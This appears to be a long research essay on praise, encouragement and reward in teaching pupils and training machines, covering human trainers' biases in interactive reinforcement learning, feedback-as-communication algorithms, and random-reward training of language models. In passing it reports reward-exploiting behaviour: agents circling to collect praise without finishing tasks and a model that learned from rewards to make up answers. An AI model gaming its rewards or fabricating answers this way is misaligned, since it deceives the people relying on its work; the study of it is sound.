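The theories disagree most about "this is good". If praise is a belief, the remark is praise only if the teacher mistakenly believes the essay is good. On Telech's theory, the remark invites the pupil to take credit she has not earned. For Smart, it is praise whatever the teacher thinks, and good praise if it works. "This is better than your last" is praise on all these theories, though only for the improvement. "Keep going" is encouragement without praise, unless the teacher's tone implies that the draft shows promise.

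The comparison with her last draft therefore seems the best of the three, since it is true, gives credit and points in a useful direction. But if the second draft had been worse than the first, the teacher could truthfully have said only "keep going" or something about a particular strength.

### Objections to encouragement without merit

A teacher who calls the failing essay good deceives the pupil if the pupil believes it. Smart would count the deception as a harm and weigh it against the benefit. One could also reply that "good" often means very little. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, show that people can use positive words in a weak sense for acts that are desirable but do not exceed expectations. This would excuse a teacher who called an adequate essay good, but not one who called a failing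 essay good, unless the teacher meant that it was good for a beginner and the pupil understood this. Saying "keep going" makes no claim about the essay, but it would still mislead the pupil if the teacher thought further effort was pointless.

Undeserved praise can also misinform people about the standard. In *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required*, Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024) studied what people infer when they see someone praised. In one experiment, 1,146 participants imagined visiting a foreign country whose customs they barely knew. Some read about a person who helped an elderly man with his bags. When a bystander praised the helper, participants estimated on average that 51% of people in that country would help, compared with 60% when the bystander only acknowledged the act and 62% when the bystander didn't comment. Participants also thought helping was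 less expected there if the bystander had praised it.

In another experiment, one player in a game kept $6 of $10 and gave $4 to someone else. An observer then praised the player, condemned the player or made a neutral comment.

| Participants' average answer | After praise | After neutral comment | After condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What players usually give | $3.40 | $3.83 | $3.93 |
| What receivers expect to get | $3.58 | $4.33 | $4.63 |
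| What this player will give next time | $4.00 | $3.97 | $4.49 |
| What players should give | $4.61 | $4.68 | $4.87 |

After praise, participants thought $4 was more generous than usual, but they did not expect the praised player to give less next time than one who had received a neutral comment. Anderson and colleagues had predicted such a drop but found only an indirect link, through participants' lower estimates of what is normal. In their later experiments, participants did judge that someone would be less likely to repeat a praised act. Yet when asked about praise in general, participants strongly expected it to make people repeat what they had done (an average of 6.34 on a scale from 1 to 7). Both beliefs could be right if praise makes an act more attractive to the person who did it and also suggests that nobody has to do it.

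These participants made predictions about imaginary moral situations, so the results only suggest how pupils might respond. But they raise a problem for deserved praise as well as undeserved praise. A bystander who sincerely praises a helper may be right about the act and still leave others falsely believing that helping is rare. A teacher can reduce this risk by stating the standard along with the praise, for example by saying that the argument has improved and that the next draft needs evidence.

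Undeserved praise may also lose its force once people recognise it. Suppose that half of a class's essays are good. If the teacher praises only those essays, a pupil who is praised can be certain that hers is good. If the teacher also praises half of the weak essays, the chance that a praised essay is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. If the teacher praises every essay, the chance is one half, and the pupil learns nothing from the praise. Undeserved praise may even hurt a pupil who recognises it. Stout quotes Adam Smith's remark that someone who praises us for what we did not do "applauds not us, but another person", and argues that such praise can be a form of harsh treatment.

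Stout and Smith use examples rather than classroom evidence, so it is uncertain how quickly praise loses its effect in practice. A defender of encouragement can also reply that a pupil may value "keep going" even if the teacher says it to everyone, because it shows that the teacher wants her to continue.

### Praising and blaming machines

Philosophers have written more about blaming machines than about praising them. Altehenger and Menges argue in *The point of blaming AI systems* that there is some reason to blame AI systems that have goals and act on them, because blame would still serve many of its purposes. It could change a system's behaviour if the system recognised blame and learned from it. Even if a self-driving car could not learn, people could blame it for putting speed before pedestrians' safety, both to protest and to show one another what they value. Blame could not serve as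 retribution, which has to harm its target, because it would probably not harm a machine. The two philosophers treat whether a machine deserves blame as a separate question.

They write only about blame, but their argument about signalling extends to praise. They and Holroyd both draw on Shoemaker and Vargas's theory of blame as a signal. People who publicly praised a car for slowing down near a school could affirm that safety matters, whatever happened inside the car. A reward in the middle of a training run usually has no audience. Its only immediate effect is on the model, which need not recognise it as praise or anything else.

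Altehenger and Menges think blame might even work better on machines than on people, because a machine that has learned its lesson will not fail to act on it through weakness of will. This assumes that the machine learns the intended lesson, but the model that Egashira and colleagues trained to write "python" learned from its rewards to make up answers.

Whether a machine can deserve praise is a separate question. Sripada argues in the talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that no reinforcement learning agent can be truly responsible for what it does, meaning a fit target for praise, blame or punishment. He describes an agent whose fixed reward function favours cheese over grapes. If it knows where its actions lead and makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese. It cannot learn to prefer grapes either, because the reward function is the standard for all its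 learning. Likewise, an agent with a bad reward function can neither choose to do good nor learn to prefer it. Adding randomness to its choices would only make it less predictable, and letting it choose its own reward function would require a higher-level one to guide the choice. Sripada leaves open whether people are also agents of this kind.

Sripada's argument best fits agents that choose actions by their expected reward. A network trained by policy gradients need not aim at its reward, as Turner points out, so the reward used in training may not limit what it can knowingly choose afterwards. The argument is also stronger for blame than for praise. Telech notes that some philosophers, including Dana Nelkin and Susan Wolf, think that deserved blame requires the ability to do otherwise but deserved praise does not. If they are right, an agent whose reward function allows it to choose only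 good actions might still deserve praise for them. Even if Sripada is right about both blame and praise, he has shown only that such machines do not merit praise. A developer could still use praise as encouragement, which does not require merit.

### Encouragement in the form of a number

The objection about deceit is weaker for a numerical reward. When a developer gives a wrong answer a reward of 1, the model does not take the number as a claim that the answer was right, so the reward does not give it a false belief about its work. Written praise in a prompt, such as "this is good", is different because a language model can interpret the words and use them in its next answer.

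False rewards can still mislead people who later read the training data, and they can distort other models. If raters prefer a poor answer in order to encourage a model, a reward model fitted to their preferences may give high scores to similar answers from any model. Holroyd describes a similar effect on bystanders, although her theory concerns people, and a reward model does not endorse any values.

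Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. Praise similarly stops teaching pupils anything once they notice that their teacher calls every essay good.

Rewards can match some of the teacher's three remarks better than others. A mark against a fixed standard is roughly equivalent to "this is good". A group-relative advantage is closer to "this is better than your last", except that it compares an answer with other attempts made at the same time. As the model improves, the group mean rises, so an answer of the same quality earns less credit, as it should from a teacher who raises the standard as pupils improve.

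A reward has no good equivalent of "keep going". The teacher can urge the pupil to write another draft without wanting the same sentences again, but a developer can't reward an answer without reinforcing it. If a developer rewards the answer 9 to the divisor question for effort, the model becomes more likely to factorise 360 correctly, which is useful, but also more likely to add where it should multiply. The developer could reward the correct steps separately, but that would be judging the steps, not encouraging the model regardless of merit. The novelty bonus that Sorg and colleagues gave their simulated bird comes closer, because it shrank whenever the bird repeated an action too soon. But it encouraged the bird to try something else, and a pupil who hears "keep going" may need to persist with the same argument and find evidence for it.

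## Human trainers who encourage learning machines

People who train a machine by rewarding it as it acts use the rewards to judge what it has just done, but many also seem to use them to encourage it or to hint at what it should do next. Most reinforcement learning algorithms treat all of these rewards as a quantity to maximize, so the machine can learn something quite different from what the trainer meant.

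### The robot kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. The trainers could guide Sophie only by dragging a mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1, which they could do whenever they liked. Sophie learned from these rewards by Q-learning, and 17 of the 18 trainers succeeded.

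On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most trainers already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' first explanation, that Sophie had earned more praise as it improved.

Trainers could also click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. The algorithm did not use these clicks, which the researchers recorded only to learn what people meant. Fifteen of the 18 trainers rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Leaving it there achieved nothing, so the researchers concluded that these rewards were hints about what to pick up next. Q-learning instead credits such a reward to the robot's last action.

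Thomaz and colleagues observed the positive bias, but encouragement is only one of their two explanations for it. Trainers may have treated Sophie as a social being that needed motivation, and several said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on punishment because a Q-learner often shows no immediate reaction to a negative reward, so punishment seemed to have no effect. Some of the positive rewards were probably hints as well.

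A later experiment supports the first explanation. Thomaz and colleagues had planned a version of the game that separated comments on the task, such as "That was good!", from general motivation, such as "Doing good Sophie!". *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues) reports that Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) found that trainers with a separate button for motivation put less encouragement into the reward channel. The remaining rewards were closer to what the algorithm assumed, and the robot learned better. In a follow-up also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) separated out the hints too, by changing the robot so that it could use guidance about its next action, and its learning improved significantly on several measures.

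There is less evidence that trainers are reluctant to punish a learner that seems alive. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues had people train an agent, drawn as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, to chase away approaching objects. Trainers left most mistakes unpunished in 15% of sessions with the dog, 15% with the arrow, and slightly lower percentages with the robot and snake. However, the task was much simpler than baking a cake, so trainers may have thought punishment was more effective.

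### Why generous rewards can prevent a task from being finished

The same bias appears in other tasks. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, yet their trainers still gave positive reward overall.

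Such generosity causes trouble when a task ends at its goal. Suppose an agent is about to finish, which will earn it 1, but it could instead wander in a circle and collect an average of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, circling forever is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.95) = 10

Finishing is worth only 1, because the episode then ends and the agent collects nothing more. Circling is therefore worth ten times as much to an agent that maximises reward, even though the trainer rewarded finishing more than any other step.

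| Discount factor | Value of circling forever | Value of finishing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1 |

Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. The same fault made the simulated bicycle ride in circles, but here it comes from ordinary people's habits. Potential-based shaping would prevent it, but they doubt that human trainers could naturally ensure that no loop yields a net reward.

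They first tested the problem with records from the 19 people who had trained the car. They built a model of each person's rewards and trained new agents on it with various discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. Some of these agents had driven well at first. However, the original trainers had been teaching agents that maximized only immediate reward, and might have behaved differently with an agent that also took future reward into account.

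Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train agents live, with each agent using one of five discount factors. The agents had to cross a 30-square maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. Again, agents with higher discount factors did worse. The rewards from 35 of the 42 trainers created at least one loop that an agent with a discount factor of 1 would have followed forever. Even half of the trainers who gave mostly negative rewards created such a loop.

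### The benefits and costs of heavier discounting

Lowering the discount factor makes circling less attractive. In the example, finishing is worth more than circling whenever the factor is below 0.5. Nearly all earlier systems for learning from human reward discounted the future more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75, for example, while designers who write their own reward functions rarely go below 0.9. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern and explain why it helped.

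An agent that discounts future rewards heavily can't learn much from a distant goal. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.60 now, but with a factor of 0.4 it is worth about 0.0001. The trainer then has to reward every correct step, and the agent learns the steps without learning what goal they lead to.

Knox and Stone found a way to avoid this problem in their maze. They sent the agent back to the start each time it reached the goal, so finishing no longer ended its rewards. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so a trainer who is generous overall does little harm. With this change, agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 succeeded about equally often.

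The agents that gave more weight to future reward had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone blocked the usual route of agents that had reached the goal five times in training. With a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way to the goal. With 0.9, only 1 of 14 did, and none with a lower factor did. Of the 19 agents with a factor of 0.99, 18 also reached the goal from each of ten starting squares off the usual route.

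This solution worked well only when the agent could update its estimates for the whole maze many times between moves. That would be impractical in a large task, so Knox and Stone also tried an agent that mainly updated squares near its current position. It took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the agent that updated the whole maze. They suspect that generous rewards again caused the problem. Visited squares had gained value from the trainer's praise while unvisited ones still had a value of zero, so the agent kept returning to squares it had already visited.

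### Rewards meant as messages

Trainers could be creating the loops by mistake while trying to provide incentives. Mark Ho, a psychologist, and his colleagues proposed instead that people use rewards to communicate. On this view, a trainer gives a dog a biscuit to tell it that it has just done the right thing, and does not expect it to work out how to get as many biscuits as possible.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested this with a virtual dog in a garden of nine tiles. The dog was supposed to walk up two tiles and right two tiles into a house, staying off the other four tiles, which were flowerbeds. In one experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs make one move apiece. After each move, they chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

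A trainer providing incentives should make sure that a dog can't gain by walking in a loop. In one such loop, the dog goes most of the way along the path, cuts back through the flowerbeds and returns to the start. Participants' responses to those six moves added up to +1.20 on average, and 35 of the 39 said they thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reanalysed these data and found that 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop from which a dog would gain, by their own account of what dogs like.

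These loops gave the dog a net reward because people praised each correct step, even if the dog could go back and repeat it. People were not generous overall, since the average response over all the moves was −0.03, which means rewards and punishments were about balanced.

Participants might have seen treats as incentives and praise as communication, which would complicate the result. Ho and colleagues therefore gave 40 people a scale with only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 a scale with only scolding and praise. The responses of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second contained profitable loops.

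Trainers become less generous as a learner improves. When 37 people trained one dog whose improvement the researchers had programmed in advance, the six-move loop earned an average of +0.67 on the last day, after two days of perfect behaviour. In another experiment, with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days, and the loop then earned +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. This weakens the evidence from that loop, but people still gave about 0.43 for each correct step along the path, and shorter loops may still have yielded a positive total reward.

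In the most direct test, Ho and colleagues had 180 people train simulated dogs that actually learned from feedback. Each person was assigned one of six learning algorithms and trained it over ten simulated days. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, while the other two treated each response from the trainer as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted. People taught both of these two to go into the house, but failed to teach the full task to any of the reward maximisers, which learned to stay on the path and collect praise without going inside.

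The reward maximisers could learn the task. Simulated trainers taught it to all six algorithms by rewarding the dog highly for entering the house and punishing it for walking backward or entering the flowerbeds. The human trainers did not switch to this method when a dog exploited their praise. They rewarded correct steps about as much for the reward maximisers as for the other dogs, and gave slightly more to dogs that could plan ahead. A second experiment with 180 people, in which the dogs never acted at random, produced the same pattern.

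Knox and Stone's trainers appear to have adapted more, since they gave a larger share of negative rewards to agents with high discount factors. But those agents also behaved worse, so the trainers may just have been punishing bad behaviour. One trainer did report that only the punishment key seemed to work.

In *Social is special* (2017), Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues argue that treating feedback only as reward also fails to explain ordinary encouragement. In their example, a toddler is struggling to open a box. Her mother smiles and encourages her, then leaves, and the child keeps trying until she succeeds. If the smiles were only rewards for trying, trying should lose its value once they stop, but the child has good reason to continue if she took them as a sign that she was close to opening the box.

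### Learners built for human teachers

Several researchers have designed algorithms that use feedback as information about an action. The policy shaping method that Cederborg and colleagues tested estimates the probability that an action is good from the number of positive comments on it minus the number of negative ones, d:

P(good) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

C is the assumed probability that any one comment is correct, set at 0.7. One positive comment gives a probability of 0.70 that the praise is correct, two give 0.84 and five give 0.99. Further praise hardly raises this estimate, and the learner gains nothing by going back to collect more.

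Cederborg and colleagues had 26 people comment on recorded games of Pac-Man and used the comments to guide a Q-learner, which still got its rewards from the game. They compared these people with a simulated teacher that knew one way of always winning. The table shows the learner's average score over 1,000 games on two boards.

| Source of comments | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
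| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The simulated teacher criticised any move that differed from its own winning strategy, even if the move was part of another winning strategy. People approved of several good strategies, which made their comments more useful.

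Silence can also be informative (see the table). Loftin and colleagues model trainers by how often they stay silent after correct and incorrect actions. If a trainer stays silent after 10% of correct actions and 90% of incorrect ones, and never misjudges an action, silence is nine times as likely after a mistake. If a trainer mostly punishes, silence suggests that the action was right. In Loftin and colleagues' first two studies, which included many experienced dog trainers, people rewarded most correct actions in 96% of sessions but left most mistakes unpunished in 56%. An algorithm that always counts silence as zero would ignore much of what these trainers communicated.

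COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, reads feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues introduced it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They argue that human feedback resembles the advantage, which for an action a in situation s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the total expected from following the current policy from state s onward. COACH replaces the advantage in a policy-gradient update with the trainer's feedback. In the version described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the feedback is −1, 0 or 1. It sets only the direction of the change, and a separate setting allows for the trainer's reaction time.

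Suppose a dog must choose between a right move worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0. If it chooses correctly 20% of the time, its average is 0.2, so the right move has an advantage of 0.8. Once it chooses correctly 90% of the time, the advantage of the same move is only 0.1. A trainer who is delighted by an early success and hardly reacts to a later one therefore gives consistent feedback in COACH's terms. A reward maximiser would treat the move as less valuable as the praise faded.

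MacGlashan and colleagues also tested whether people give feedback in this way. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), they showed people a series of good, average or bad policies and found that feedback depended on the quality of what people had seen before. However, the match with the advantage is imperfect. The advantage of a step that a learner always takes is zero, but people were still giving Ho and colleagues' dog about 0.43 for each correct step after it had behaved perfectly for a week.

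COACH can also behave suboptimally when the trainer's feedback is an ordinary reward or indicates the right action, and even when it is the advantage, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three kinds of feedback.

### Matching the update to the teacher's meaning

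Whether encouragement helps or harms a learner depends on how the update rule uses it. If a trainer adds 0.5 to the feedback for every action, good or bad, as encouragement, a learner that maximises long-term reward may avoid finishing its task. The same bonus would not change the choices of a learner that considers only immediate reward, because it raises the reward for every action equally. It also would not change COACH's expected update, where it acts like a constant baseline.

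None of these learners would benefit from such encouragement. Philosophers who defend encouragement assume that it can keep a person trying, but these algorithms have no motivation to lose. Encouragement can teach them only if it depends on what they do, as praise for a step toward the house does.

Trainers may mean different things by the same praise. Of the 39 people who responded to single moves by Ho's dogs, 15 mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 tended to reward any move onto the path, even one away from the house, apparently to teach the dog to stay off the flowerbeds. A learner that took each reward as approval of the exact move would interpret the first group well, but from the second it would learn to stay on the path and little about which way to go.

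Encouragement therefore works when the learner's update rule treats it as the trainer intended. A designer can use an algorithm that estimates this intent from the trainer's habits, as Loftin and colleagues propose, or give trainers separate ways to judge, guide and encourage, as Thomaz and Breazeal did.

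## Training on random rewards and on preferences between poor answers

Human praise teaches a machine only if it depends on what the machine does, but training on random rewards, which depend only on chance, has sometimes made language models better at maths. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when only correct answers earned rewards. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer that contained a boxed result raised it by 13.8. Most other model families gained little or got worse.

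If the gains are real, a reward can help without carrying any information about quality. By the effect standard, rewarding this model by coin toss would then be better than not training it, though still worse than using an answer key. The result is also surprising in theory, because a fair coin rewards half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. J is therefore zero, and Gupta and Joshi report that the theory predicts only drift in that case.

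### How a coin toss can change a model

If coin tosses set the rewards for a group of answers, GRPO makes the answers that got heads more likely and the others less likely. If every coin had landed the other way, the update would have been exactly the opposite. The two results are equally likely, so the average update is zero.

But each training step applies one particular update rather than the average update, and the model's next answers come from the changed policy. Over hundreds of steps, the parameters can move far from their starting values.

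The model and its prompts limit where they wander. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that for coin-toss rewards and a group of G answers, the update ĝ has

E[ĝ] = 0 and Cov(ĝ) = ((1 − 2^(1−G)) / G) · F

Here F is the average of ∇ log π(y | x) times its transpose, over the answers the model gives to prompt x. It is large in directions that would make some of the model's usual answers more probable and others less. If a model sometimes factorises 360 and sometimes lists its divisors, rewards assigned by coin toss can make either method more common, but they can't reinforce a method that the model never tries.

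Updates that average zero can still change average behaviour. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.1 and a single parameter controls this through the logistic function. Moving the parameter up by 1 raises the probability to 0.232, and moving it down by 1 lowers it to 0.039. The average of the two is 0.136, up from 0.1. If the model starts at 0.9, the same two moves lower the average to 0.864. Choosing between the moves by coin flip therefore pushes the average toward one half, whichever answer is right. In real training, the steps themselves may not average zero, because the optimiser rescales each update using earlier ones.

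Random rewards give the model no information about which answers are right. Mao and colleagues prove that when a coin toss decides the reward, replacing the answer key with any other leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. Any consistent improvement must therefore come from the model, its prompts or the training algorithm.

### Clipping

Shao and colleagues suggested that the algorithm, GRPO, was responsible. It usually includes clipping, which removes the incentive to change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before clipping takes effect, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which would help if its usual way of reasoning is good.

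Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-toss rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In an early set of experiments by Mao and colleagues, clipping never took effect. Five of the 15 random-reward runs with four answers per question still gained more than 10 points, but none of the 15 runs with eight answers did.

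Clipping therefore isn't necessary for the gains, and Shao and colleagues had also seen some successful runs without it. Clipping does make the model's answers less varied and training more stable. In a run without clipping, a version of Llama-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, improved in accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its updates became very large around step 150 and its accuracy fell sharply.

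### Test problems in earlier training

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2.0% correctly.

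Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse.

They also found that part of the gain on MATH-500 came from the test format. The standard chat template, a fixed layout placed around each question, lowers the untrained model's score, so much of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template.

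*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As the model trained on incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to it, but the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of memorised answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated tests by adjusting particular neurons. On LiveMathBench, the model's accuracy improved only slightly, and on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They tentatively attribute this to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

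This is strong evidence that memorised answers inflated Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but it doesn't show that every gain requires memorisation. Chen and colleagues argue that memorisation isn't required, because the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also improved with random rewards. This is weak evidence, since both its base model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. Their result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more useful, because that model may also have been trained on the test yet did not make similar gains. Contamination alone is therefore apparently not enough to produce them.

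Mao and colleagues provide better evidence against the view that contamination alone explains the gains. They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing, so a model was unlikely to have memorised the answers. Some models still improved greatly in some runs with random rewards. The later part of training for their main model, OLMo-2-1124-7B, had included similar school maths, so the model could draw on a familiar skill.

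### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues explain the gains by the number of right answers the model already gives. Suppose n of its G answers are right. With correct rewards, before dividing by the standard deviation, the right answers have a total advantage of

n(G − n) / G

With random rewards, some of this advantage goes to wrong answers instead. Chen and colleagues call the loss "damage" and show that its expected value is also n(G − n)/G. For 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. They conclude that strong models are harmed less by random rewards and are more likely to improve.

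The formula may explain why training is steadier for strong models, since the variance of the damage also shrinks once most answers are right, but it doesn't explain why they improve. The expected damage equals the whole advantage that right answers would have had, so under random rewards their average total advantage is zero however many there are. A strong model loses less only because it had less to gain. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with 2 right answers out of 16 has the same expected damage as one with 14.

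Their experiments suggest that a model's strength matters. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. The stronger reasoning model QwQ-32B and the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs both improved early in training on the same problems. However, these models differ in many other ways, and each trained on its own answers.

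### Two learners with identical answers and rewards

Mao and colleagues treated the model being trained and the answers it learns from as separate factors. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-1124-7B. The earlier one came from the end of pre-training, after training on 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text. The later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens during mid-training, which uses more high-quality and task-focused material.

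Each checkpoint answered 500 questions four times. The researchers saved the answers, tossed a coin to set the reward for each one, and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. They repeated this 16 times with different answers and coin tosses. The medians in the table are calculated from the scores of the individual runs.

| Source of answers | Learner | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Median accuracy after | Best accuracy after |
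|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 2.75% | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 11.5% | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 19.0% | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from both sets of answers. The number of rewarded wrong answers was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain the difference. Some property of the checkpoint itself must affect how much it gains from the same training signal.

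Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. When the later checkpoint learned from the earlier one's answers, its median accuracy fell from 13.5% to 11.5%. A single run that reached 80.0% accounts for most of the mean gain, which drops to about 0.4 points without it. Mao and colleagues had planned six tests of the difference between learners, and only one remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. It showed that the later checkpoint's accuracy changed more than the earlier one's, in either direction, when both learned from the earlier checkpoint's answers. The evidence that the later checkpoint is more changeable is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more likely to improve.

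The results also depend on how answers are scored. Some models answer a question, then write and answer a new one, so the main scoring method could pick up the wrong number. When the researchers ignored everything after the invented question, the earlier checkpoint's starting accuracy rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, well above the later checkpoint's 14.5%. On this measure, training lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the source of the answers, and raised the later one's to 38.4% or 39.3%. The two checkpoints still responded differently to the same signal, but the earlier one no longer looks weak or unresponsive. Some of the change was probably in how the models presented their answers.

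### A maths instruction with no problem to solve

Mao and colleagues next removed the maths problems from training. They used a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5% on the test problems. In one condition, the prompt told the model to solve the maths problem and show its reasoning, but the question was a string of random tokens. In another, the whole prompt was random. In both, the researchers rewarded responses by coin flip and tested the model on real problems.

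Accuracy rose to as much as 68.5% with the instruction, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every check in all 32 runs without it. The first three rows of the table below include the instruction.

| Training prompts | Runs | Best final accuracy | Mean final accuracy | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real maths problems | 32 | 78.0% | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
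| Exam questions on other subjects | 16 | 86.5% | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens | 32 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens, no instruction | 32 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

The best runs suggest that a reminder of the task is enough for a model to improve at it. This fits the mathematics of random updates, because a maths instruction makes the model produce something like mathematical reasoning, and the random rewards then strengthen or weaken different versions of that reasoning. A prompt of random tokens does nothing to elicit it.

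These changes were usually not improvements. Of the 32 runs with the instruction and random tokens, 19 ended below the starting accuracy, and the mean of all 32 was lower than that of the runs without the instruction. Half of the runs with the instruction changed by more than 10 points, up or down, while none of the runs without it did. That difference is statistically clear, but the difference in the number of large gains, four against none, is not. The researchers also removed digits and words such as "solve" from the fully random prompts, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

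Real maths problems did no better. They produced the lowest mean in the table and the most collapses, although the best run reached 78.0%.

### Reachability

Mao and colleagues use these results to define reachability, which measures how good a model could become with further training. For a starting model θ₀ and a training budget B,

Reach_B(θ₀) = the maximum, over the allowed training methods, of E[performance after training]

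Strictly, it is a supremum, since there may be no method that attains the maximum. The expectation is over chance events in training, such as which answers the model samples. Random rewards are one allowed method, so their average result is a lower bound on what the model can reach without being told which answers are right.

The researchers measured this at 37 checkpoints in OLMo-2's training and describe three stages. After 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. By the end of pre-training, correct rewards produced a mean gain of 79.5 points, but random rewards produced only 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens, random rewards produced a mean gain of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. They call the model "autodidactic" at this last stage.

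This gain of 26.8 points is the paper's best evidence that random rewards can help on average, but the mean effect exceeded 10 points at only three of the 12 checkpoints tested in mid-training, and at the worst checkpoint it was a loss of 11.8 points. With correct rewards, almost every run in mid-training ended above 95%.

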